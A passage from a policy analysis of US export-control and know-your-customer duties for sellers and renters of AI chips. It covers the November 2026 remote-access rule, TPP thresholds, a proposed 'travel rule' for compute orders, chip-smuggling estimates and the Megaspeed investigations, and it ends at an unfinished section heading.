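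The EU's travel rule has a similar limit. Regulation 2023/1113 allows firms to process the personal data they collect under it only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and bans commercial use. Such a limit reduces the loss of privacy without removing any field from the message, but legislators can widen the permitted purposes after firms have collected the data.

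## What must sellers of compute already find out and report about their customers?

Sellers of computing power have no travel rule to follow, but US export-control law requires some of them to find out who their customers are. Until recently, the law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, mattered to sellers mainly when they sent a chip abroad. Since November 2026, it can also apply when a new customer starts using a chip already installed in another country.

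### Why renting out a chip was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a statement of how it interprets its own regulations, concluding that export controls do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. A company made an export if it shipped hardware or software out of the country or let people abroad download software. There was no export if a foreign customer only used software on an American server and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

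The opinion was based on where the physical item goes. A customer who rents a chip gets the results of its calculations but never possesses the chip. This makes little difference to an AI developer, because a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on owned chips.

The gap became more important as BIS tightened controls on physical shipments. In November 2023 it began to require a license to send advanced chips, whatever their destination, to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement had remained in force throughout, despite doubts about a later rule. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licensed supplier to buy 1,000 advanced chips, but it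 could rent the same number from a nearby data center.

BIS had narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025. It warned chip suppliers that they might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models were intended for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### The 2024 plan to make cloud providers check foreign customers

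In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to regulate American cloud providers directly, without changing what counts as an export. Providers would have to check who their customers are, as called for in a January 2021 executive order on hackers who rent American servers to disguise where their attacks come from. They would also have to report on the training of large AI models, a requirement that came from Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023.

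The first part would have given cloud providers something close to a bank's KYC duty. A provider would have had to determine whether each new customer was American or foreign. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to log in, and to identify and verify the customer's beneficial owners. The provider would have kept these details itself and certified to the department every year that its checks were adequate. Its foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks.

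The second part would have required providers to report to the government, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. A foreign reseller would have reported to the American provider, which would have had up to 30 days from the transaction to inform the department. This was the only step in the plan where identity data would have passed from firm to firm, as it does under the travel rule.

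The proposal left the definition of a large model for later. Executive Order 14110 had provisionally defined it as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. Very few foreign customers rent clusters that large. For smaller customers, the provider would have kept a file that officials saw only if they had a reason to ask for it.

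The department took comments until April 2024 and had not adopted the plan when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order survived, but the department still does not appear to have finalized the customer checks. The proposal, which Al Ramiah and colleagues called a strong precedent for vetting cloud customers, never bound any provider.

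California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to ask what they wanted it for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Another attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with exceptions for smaller shipments. Under one exception, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, the recipient had to sign a certification, which had to reach BIS within 30 days of the export. BIS also had to be notified before any shipment with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip capacity in US export controls) of 3,200,000 or more, or about 200 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it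 would not enforce the rule.

### Selling chips to China on condition of a customer list

The first duty of this kind to take effect applied to chips bound for China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia H200-class chips to China and Macau, and began to judge them case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions.

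Some of the conditions protect American buyers. For example, the total computing capacity of any product that an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

Other requirements concern the people who will use the chips. The company receiving the chips must run KYC checks to prevent military users and parties on certain US blacklists from gaining remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes this as a duty on recipients to vet their own customers and end users. The exporter must get a description of these checks and submit it to BIS. It must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North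 Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

Suppose an American distributor wants to sell 500 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen, which plans to rent them to a game studio, a carmaker and a hospital group. The distributor must get the three names from the cloud company and include them in its application to BIS. BIS therefore knows who will use the chips before they leave the United States, whereas under the travel rule the names stay with the banks.

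The list's accuracy depends on the cloud company's answers. BIS plans to check applicants' statements routinely, by whatever method it considers appropriate, but its officials can't inspect a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation. The list also describes only the intended customers. If another customer takes over the game studio's share of the chips six months later, the rule sets no timetable for telling BIS, although an individual license could.

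Under the same rule, when the recipient or its customers offer cloud services, the exporter must verify that they will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. An American regulation therefore already links weight transfers to the identity of whoever receives the weights, but only for models trained on these chips. The rule doesn't specify how an exporter could detect such a transfer after the chips have left the country.

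BIS expected the change to bring 100 more license applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork. That is 17 minutes per application, which seems far too little time to collect a customer list and descriptions of KYC checks and the building's security. Most of the actual burden probably falls on the recipient.

Under the policy, BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for chips going to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of buying H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur, although it could still rent them in Kuala Lumpur without a license.

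### How the remote-access rule reaches a rented chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule on November 16, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. An executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write. The Treasury also administers the American travel rule, through FinCEN, but the compute rule it helped write is mainly a licensing system.

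Under the rule, a remote customer's use of chips can now make a license necessary. The license requirement still applies to the chips, and the rule does not redefine cloud computing as an export. Wiley considers that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), both direct and indirect access count, so the license requirement still applies when there is a reseller between the data center and the end user. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

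The duty also covers later changes of use. American export law regulates "in-country transfers", which include a change in the use or user of an item within one foreign country. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer in sufficient quantity, that change needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the duty falls on whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in the original purchase.

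The US can impose this duty on a Malaysian company because of the chips the company owns. BIS claims authority over American chips wherever they are and, under its foreign direct product rule, over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A foreign-made product is often exempt from US export law if American parts make up only a small share of it. Morrison Foerster explains that this exception does not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign server does not remove the duty.

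The duty seems to leave a gap inside the United States, because it depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. An American company that runs its chips in Virginia and rents them to a developer in Shanghai does none of these, so it appears to need no license under this rule. The 2024 proposal, since abandoned, would have covered that company.

### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

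The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
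|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The January rule provides a check on the order of magnitude. It covers chips below 21,000 TPP, and a data center would need more than 570 chips even if each one were at that limit.

This is far below the scale at which developers train the largest models. At 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, a common regulatory threshold. The provisional trigger behind the 2024 proposal required a cluster more than 100 times larger. BIS evidently wanted to cover running models as well as training them, and its background to the rule mentions both.

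TPP measures capacity regardless of how long it is rented, so a customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend is above the threshold, while one who rents 700 for three years is below it.

Customers can try to stay below the threshold by splitting an order, as bank customers do. The rule partly prevents this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer who rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites is over the limit with 800, but if the sites are not linked, each group of 400 counts separately.

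Splitting is less useful for compute than for money. Chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, so two clusters with no fast connection are a poor substitute for one cluster of twice the size. But separate clusters work well for running a finished model, since each can serve different users.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves such customers from the rest. A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of eight unrelated Chinese firms would need a license if BIS adds up their computing power, but not if it counts each firm separately. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on the threshold and on how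 computing power is added up.

### Whose headquarters, and how hard must the seller look?

A customer falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of the embargoed countries. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in London.

Suppliers have to find out more than this test suggests. BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. For example, a startup headquartered in Singapore and owned by three investors living in Shanghai has no parent company, so it may well fall outside the license duty. The data center still has to find out about the investors, if only to decide whether someone in Shanghai really runs the business. On this point the compute rule requires more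 than the travel rule, whose payment message has no field for a beneficial owner.

The license duty depends on what the supplier knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to investigate. A data center therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions when a new company with no website wants 1,000 chips and pays from a Hong Kong account. But a supplier who makes reasonable checks and is told a convincing lie probably lacks knowledge, so it may have broken no rule even if a Chinese developer ends up with the chips.

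The remote-access rule is less specific than the duties on banks because it sets the goal and lets suppliers decide which documents are sufficient. That makes it easier to apply to unfamiliar business arrangements. But two honest data centers may check the same customer very differently, and if one questions a customer closely, the customer can try the other.

Suppose a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owns 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a reseller in Singapore. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the data center needs to know whom the reseller serves. If the reseller serves a single Chinese developer, the data center or the reseller must have a license before the service begins. If the developer takes only 700 chips, the total is about 11.1 million and no license is necessary. If it later adds 100 chips at a linked site in Singapore, the total rises to about 12.7 million and a license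 becomes necessary. Someone has to notice the increase, even though the two sites may have different managers and customer records.

BIS will learn about the developer only when a license is required. There is no standard format for the Johor company to request the end user's name from the reseller, or for the reseller to reply.

### Services that were already running

Some data centers were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days from its effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording puts a data center's supply of new chips at risk but does not clearly make the existing service illegal.

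The caution may reflect a legal difficulty. These companies bought their chips and signed their contracts when BIS's published opinion was that renting out capacity was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. A company that disagrees could sue BIS, but it might hesitate because BIS also decides whether it can buy its next generation of chips.

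BIS was similarly careful in its May 2026 guidance on physical shipments. Hogan Lovells reports that data centers that may have received chips without the necessary license did not have to stop using them until further notice.

### Recommender systems and American-owned buyers

The license duty does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for this purpose and reporting requirements are met.

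The exemption will be hard to police, because the same chip can rank videos and train a language model. The supplier will often have to rely on the customer's word, as Egan and Heim expected of any rule that depends on what compute is used for. The exemption is also attractive to a company that wants thousands of chips for something else, because an online shop has a good reason to rent that many.

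The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use the compute. Suppliers must apply even if the buyer is a local hospital with no connection to China. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

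Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second duty if BIS receives regular reports. Stan says the American companies themselves report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. These are often the same company, because large American cloud providers ship chips to their own foreign data centers. The exemption removes only the license requirement for the destination, so an American-owned data center in Singapore still needs a license to supply a Chinese company above the threshold.

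The monthly reports are the part of current law most like Australia's transfer reports. But Australia collects reports on everybody's transfers, while BIS collects them from the buyers it trusts most and requires the others to get permission first.

Checks also apply at the manufacturing stage, before there is a chip to sell. Factories that make or package advanced chips have to presume that a design is for a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which exports need a license. This prevents a Chinese firm from avoiding the controls on Nvidia's products by having a factory in a third country make an equivalent chip of its own design.

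The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting certain model weights, and threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Congress and other governments

BIS had to build its rule around chips because its power to regulate remote access itself is in doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities that export-control law covers. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024 that the Senate did not pass. The Senate does not appear to have approved the new version. If the bill became law, BIS could regulate the Virginia data center as well as the one in Johor.

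Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It too seems not to have become law. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced it in the Senate, had also written to the Commerce Secretary urging the United States to help Malaysia screen the beneficial owners of its many new data center companies for links to the Chinese Communist Party (Cotton, 2025).

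Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement applies to moving chips, so it does not cover a Malaysian data center that rents chips to a foreign customer without shipping them abroad.

Singapore does not seem to have a general rule requiring data centers to identify the end users of large amounts of compute. Its ministries responded to the American rule by opening talks with US authorities and looking for ways to preserve "trusted access" to advanced chips for legitimate businesses, according to EconoTimes.

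Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. No one, including the seller, has to notify the Commission that a customer has rented computers for such training. Britain does not appear to require either kind of notice.

Chinese cloud companies ask for identity documents before they rent out a server on the mainland, because Chinese law requires many internet services to register users under their real names. This lets the authorities find out who rented a machine. The requirement exists mainly to control what people do and publish online, and it is the same for a small website as for a large cluster.

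The American duties therefore remain the most specific. The table sets them beside the abandoned cloud proposal and the nearest foreign rules.

| Rule | Who must find out | What they must know | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US cloud proposal (not in force) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Identity and beneficial owners of foreign customers; size and dates of very large training runs | Commerce Department, for the training runs only | Within 15 days of the transaction, or 30 if it came through a reseller |
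| US chip sales to China, January 2026 | Exporter, relying on the recipient | Cloud customers from eight listed places; the recipient's KYC checks and security | BIS | Before export, as part of the license process |
| Remote-access rule: new shipments | Exporter or other supplier | Whether the data center will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from restricted countries | BIS | Before shipment |
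| Remote-access rule: change of use | Data center owner, operator or other party making the change | Whether a new or growing service will pass the same threshold | BIS | Before the service passes the threshold |
| Remote-access rule: existing services | Data center | Whether the service already exceeds the threshold | BIS | In time to have a license by February 17, 2027 |
| Remote-access rule: five added countries | Exporter or other supplier | Where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | BIS | Before shipment, or monthly for American-owned buyers |
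| Malaysian chip permit | Exporter or shipper | Whether a shipment contains high-performance American AI chips | Malaysian authorities | At least 30 days before the chips move |
| EU AI Act | Model developer | Whether training has used more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks |

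## Could identity data travel with a compute order?

A data center that wants to know who uses its chips has to ask its customer. If that customer is a reseller, the reseller has that information. The American remote-access rule makes the data center responsible for identifying the user but doesn't give it a standard way to ask. A travel rule for compute would require the reseller to send the end user's identity data with the order.

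### What Egan and Heim proposed

In 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify who was renting their most powerful computers. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require this for customers using roughly as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a few models at first.

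For each such customer, the provider would have collected proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also have recorded the nationality, date of birth, home address and identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner, which is far more than a bank puts in a payment message. The customer would have had to explain in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer was subletting the compute, the provider would have looked into the subtenants "where relevant".

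The provider would have added up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would have lost access. Egan and Heim thought this would rarely happen, because anyone who needs thousands of scarce chips has to negotiate with a sales team well in advance. They also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a genuine legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

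The government would have learned only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs included unexplained funding, logins from a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than the best current models needed. Officials could then have ordered the provider to pause or end the customer's service.

Much of this responds to failures in banking. Banks ignored their reporting duties until a regulator imposed a serious fine, so Egan and Heim recommended substantial penalties and suggested rewards for whistleblowers. Bank customers split their transactions to avoid being reported, so under their proposal compute providers would look for one customer posing as several and share information with each other. Shell companies would remain a problem, but Egan and Heim pointed out that so few customers need this much compute that officials could investigate each one. Bank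 regulators could not do this because banks have too many customers.

No government appears to have adopted the whole scheme. The US Commerce Department proposed much of it in January 2024 but never finalized the proposal, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has since called again for a KYC scheme to enforce existing chip rules. The remote-access rule now imposes a related duty, but it covers different customers. Egan and Heim would have required a license only for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The rule covers every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to check American customers, so that the government could see who was building the most capable models anywhere.

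### Sending names back up the chain

Chips often pass from a seller to a data center, and a reseller then rents the data center's capacity to a developer. If each company checks only its own customer, an investigator has to visit them one at a time.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute registry and a chain-of-custody record for chips, combined with KYC checks on compute buyers. A chain-of-custody record tracks the hardware, while a travel rule would cover each order to use it. Neither can replace the other, because a chip can stay in the same rack for years while its users change every month.

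The US policy on selling chips to China already requires the exporter to name certain cloud customers of the company receiving the chips, which is one step beyond the exporter's direct customer. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license for chips going to China from a third country.

Nobody seems to have published a payment-style message for compute, but FATF's fields suggest what one might contain. The table matches those fields to a compute rental and adds the purpose of the transaction, which FATF does not require for payments.

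| Payment field | Nearest equivalent for compute | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | The company supplying the compute, usually the data center's operator | The reseller, from its contract |
| Beneficiary | The end user, its ultimate parent and its beneficial owners | Whoever deals directly with the end user |
| Account | The customer's cloud account and the site where the chips are | The reseller for the account, the data center for the site |
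| Amount | Type and number of chips, and the length of the rental | The data center, from its own records |
| Purpose | A broad category, such as training a model or running one | Nobody with certainty, though usage patterns give clues |

In a payment, the identity data goes in the same direction as the money. Compute goes from the data center to the developer, who is usually the party to be identified. The developer's name therefore has to go the other way, from the reseller back to the data center, before the service starts.

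The amount of compute is the most reliable field, because the data center operator can measure it without relying on information from others. An account number is less useful than in banking, since a developer can open several cloud accounts. A common company identifier, such as the Legal Entity Identifier that FATF prefers for payments, would connect accounts opened in the same company's name. Unlike a payment message, the compute message would also name the end user's owners.

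A rental also continues over time, unlike a payment, so the reseller would have to send a new message whenever the developer added a significant number of chips or passed some on to someone else.

### One thousand chips for 90 days

A speech-recognition company in Istanbul wants 1,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days. It rents them from a reseller in Singapore, which leases them from a data center in Johor. The data center bought them from an American supplier.

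Under a travel rule, the reseller would verify the Istanbul company's registration, parent and owners. It would then send these details to the data center in Johor with the order for 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, for training. The data center would check that the order's numbers matched its lease, look for missing fields and compare the names with the lists of restricted parties. It wouldn't have to verify the owners again, just as a payer's bank does not verify the payee. If the parent company field was empty, the data center could withhold access until the reseller filled it in.

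The data center could also pass the message to the American supplier. The supplier no longer controls the chips, so it couldn't stop the service, but it could consider the information when the data center next placed an order.

If the Istanbul company belongs to a company in Shenzhen, an honest reseller names the parent in its message. The order exceeds the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, so the service needs a license. Without the message, the data center might know only that a company in Singapore had leased 1,000 chips.

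But if a Turkish lawyer holds the shares as a nominee for the Shenzhen company, and the reseller believes the lawyer is the owner, every field will be complete and the service will start.

A dishonest reseller could instead name a real Turkish university that knows nothing about the order. The data center could catch this by asking the university directly to confirm the order. This would serve the same purpose as FATF's alignment check for payments, and with orders this large, a person could do it.

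The Istanbul company would be harder to catch if it let someone else use 300 of the chips in the second month. The reseller might not notice, and the company doesn't normally sell compute, so it may have no license or compliance staff. A travel rule for compute would therefore have to require any customer above the threshold to report when it passes on capacity.

### Dollars, capacity or total operations?

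FATF's threshold of 1,000 dollars would be far too low for compute. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour for an H100, which the cost examples below also use, 1,000 dollars buys 500 hours, or one chip for about three weeks. Legislators could choose a much higher amount, and the invoice would show whether an order exceeded it. But as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more operations, so ever larger training runs would fall below a fixed dollar threshold. Related companies could also charge each other an artificially low price to stay below it.

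The other options are capacity, meaning how fast the rented chips can calculate, and the total number of operations they perform. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that they run at 40 percent of their top speed during training. At that rate, the 760 H100s that reach the remote-access threshold perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The chips would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the provisional US threshold for a large model in 2023. A developer would replace them long before then. The table makes the same calculation for two larger clusters. The middle row comes from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. According to JD Supra, if a planned shipment exceeded the capacity in that row, BIS had to receive the recipient's certification before the first export.

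| Capacity threshold | Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (remote-access rule) | 760 | About a year | About ten and a half years |
| 253,000,000 TPP (AI Diffusion Rule certification) | 16,000 | 18 days | Six months |
| 10²⁰ operations per second (2023 US order) | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A government that wants to know only about the largest training runs would therefore gain little from reports on 760-chip customers. A threshold that low makes sense if the government also wants to know who is running finished models for many users or training smaller ones. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss nearly all of that activity. Even the Istanbul company, with 1,000 chips, would perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in its 90 days.

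Total operations are a better guide to how capable a trained model may be, but nobody knows the total when the rental starts. Some of the compute also goes into experiments. Egan and Heim say the whole development process may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run. If a developer divides the work among several providers, none of them sees the total.

The contract specifies capacity, so capacity is a better trigger than total operations for sending identity data before the service begins. Total operations could trigger a separate report to the government later, when a customer's accumulated chip-hours suggest a very large training run.

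Any fixed threshold would soon need revising. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues for three years, quarterly sales will be almost 16 times larger, and an order of 12 million TPP may be routine. One way to keep up is to let a regulator update the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can do this for the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full Parliament's approval.

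### Paperwork is cheap, but waiting is not

Renting 760 H100s for a 30-day month costs about 1.09 million dollars. If compiling a file on the customer and its owners costs 5,000 dollars, that adds about half a percent to the first month's rent, or 0.04 percent to a year's rent. Even a difficult investigation costing 50,000 dollars would add less than half a percent to a year's rent.

For a customer renting eight chips, the same 5,000-dollar file would add 43 percent to the first month's rent. The burden therefore depends far more on the threshold than on how efficient the check is.

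Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low, partly because large providers have compliance staff, but they had a much higher threshold in mind. A rule with a threshold of 12 million TPP would also apply to small resellers, which may have to hire someone or pay a law firm to comply.

Delay could cost much more than preparing the file. The 1,000 chips in Johor earn 48,000 dollars a day, so ten idle days while the reseller looks for a shareholder's papers would cost 480,000 dollars. A drafter could reduce this by letting firms prepare the file before the chips become available or reuse a recent one.

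### Missing chips and hidden users

Chip smuggling to China is large, but estimates of its size vary widely. They are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed as the chips being counted. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, enough for more than 850 customers to each rent the threshold amount for remote access. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

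In an earlier working paper released by the think tank CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The US Department of Justice (2026) says it has charged 17 people under the Trump administration, in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

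Smugglers won't send accurate messages about the chips they divert, but missing messages could still alert a supplier to possible diversion. Suppose a supplier has sold 10,000 chips to a data center and receives identity data for the users of only 3,000. The other 7,000 may be idle, in use by the owner, rented out in small lots, or smuggled to Shenzhen. The supplier can't tell which, but it has a reason to ask before selling the data center more chips.

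Somebody would have to make that comparison, and the travel rule assigns that job to no one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a mismatch in national trade totals. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. It isn't proof, since customs agencies can differ in how they classify goods and record shipments that pass through a third country. Researchers could see the gap only because both governments publish totals. A rule that keeps records at private firms would not produce such totals.

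Individual shipments are harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts. A travel rule would not have exposed these sales, because the companies in the last part of the chain had no reason to comply with an American-style rule.

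An end-user declaration can help investigators even when it is false. Singapore opened a fraud case in early 2025 over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, and a Singaporean minister, K. Shanmugam, said he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025). If every seller had to name an end user, police could contact that company, and a false name would be evidence against whoever supplied it.

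Sending identity data with a compute order should work best against hidden rentals, where the chips stay put and a provider still controls access. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying such reports. Carrying the data by hand avoids sending it over the internet, but somebody still has to rent the machines. If the engineers' employer rented them through an honest reseller, the identity data sent with the order would include the names of the employer and its parent company.

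Public evidence about customers who split rentals among providers is scarce. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent any amount without a license, so it had no threshold to avoid. Egan and Heim expected developers to divide large projects into smaller ones once a threshold existed. A travel rule would not expose these developers if each order stayed below the threshold.

### The Megaspeed investigations

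Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS counts $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025 and describes a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China.

According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion worth of advanced Nvidia products. Most of them came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which the newspaper noted was not necessarily illegal.

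Other reports raised the possibility that some chips had gone elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report of nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and of a Malaysian data center where US officials found chips still in their boxes. The chips may have been kept in boxes for resale or because the data center did not yet have an electricity connection.

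The Department of Justice says the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

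Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia faced any reported charges as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

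Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed its operations over six months and that there was "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia also says it investigated the diversion claims and that they were "debunked". Megaspeed has since promised to cooperate with US authorities, according to AP's *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026).

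The Department of Justice has not endorsed Megaspeed's account of the inspections, and the department's investigation continues. Nvidia is not a neutral judge either, because it sells the chips. In November 2026 it also began investigating its then chief executive over a relationship he had acknowledged with Megaspeed's former chief executive.

An inspector can count the chips in a building but may not be able to tell who has been using them over the internet. If Megaspeed was renting capacity to Chinese companies, a travel rule would have required that the data centers receive those companies' names, which investigators could have compared with network records. Nvidia would also have had the records of indirect sales at hand when the Commerce Department asked for them.

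It would have helped less in establishing who owned Megaspeed itself, because Megaspeed would have supplied that information. The company selling the chips was responsible for checking it, so an ordinary KYC check should already have raised questions about Megaspeed's ownership.

### Confidential customers and lost business

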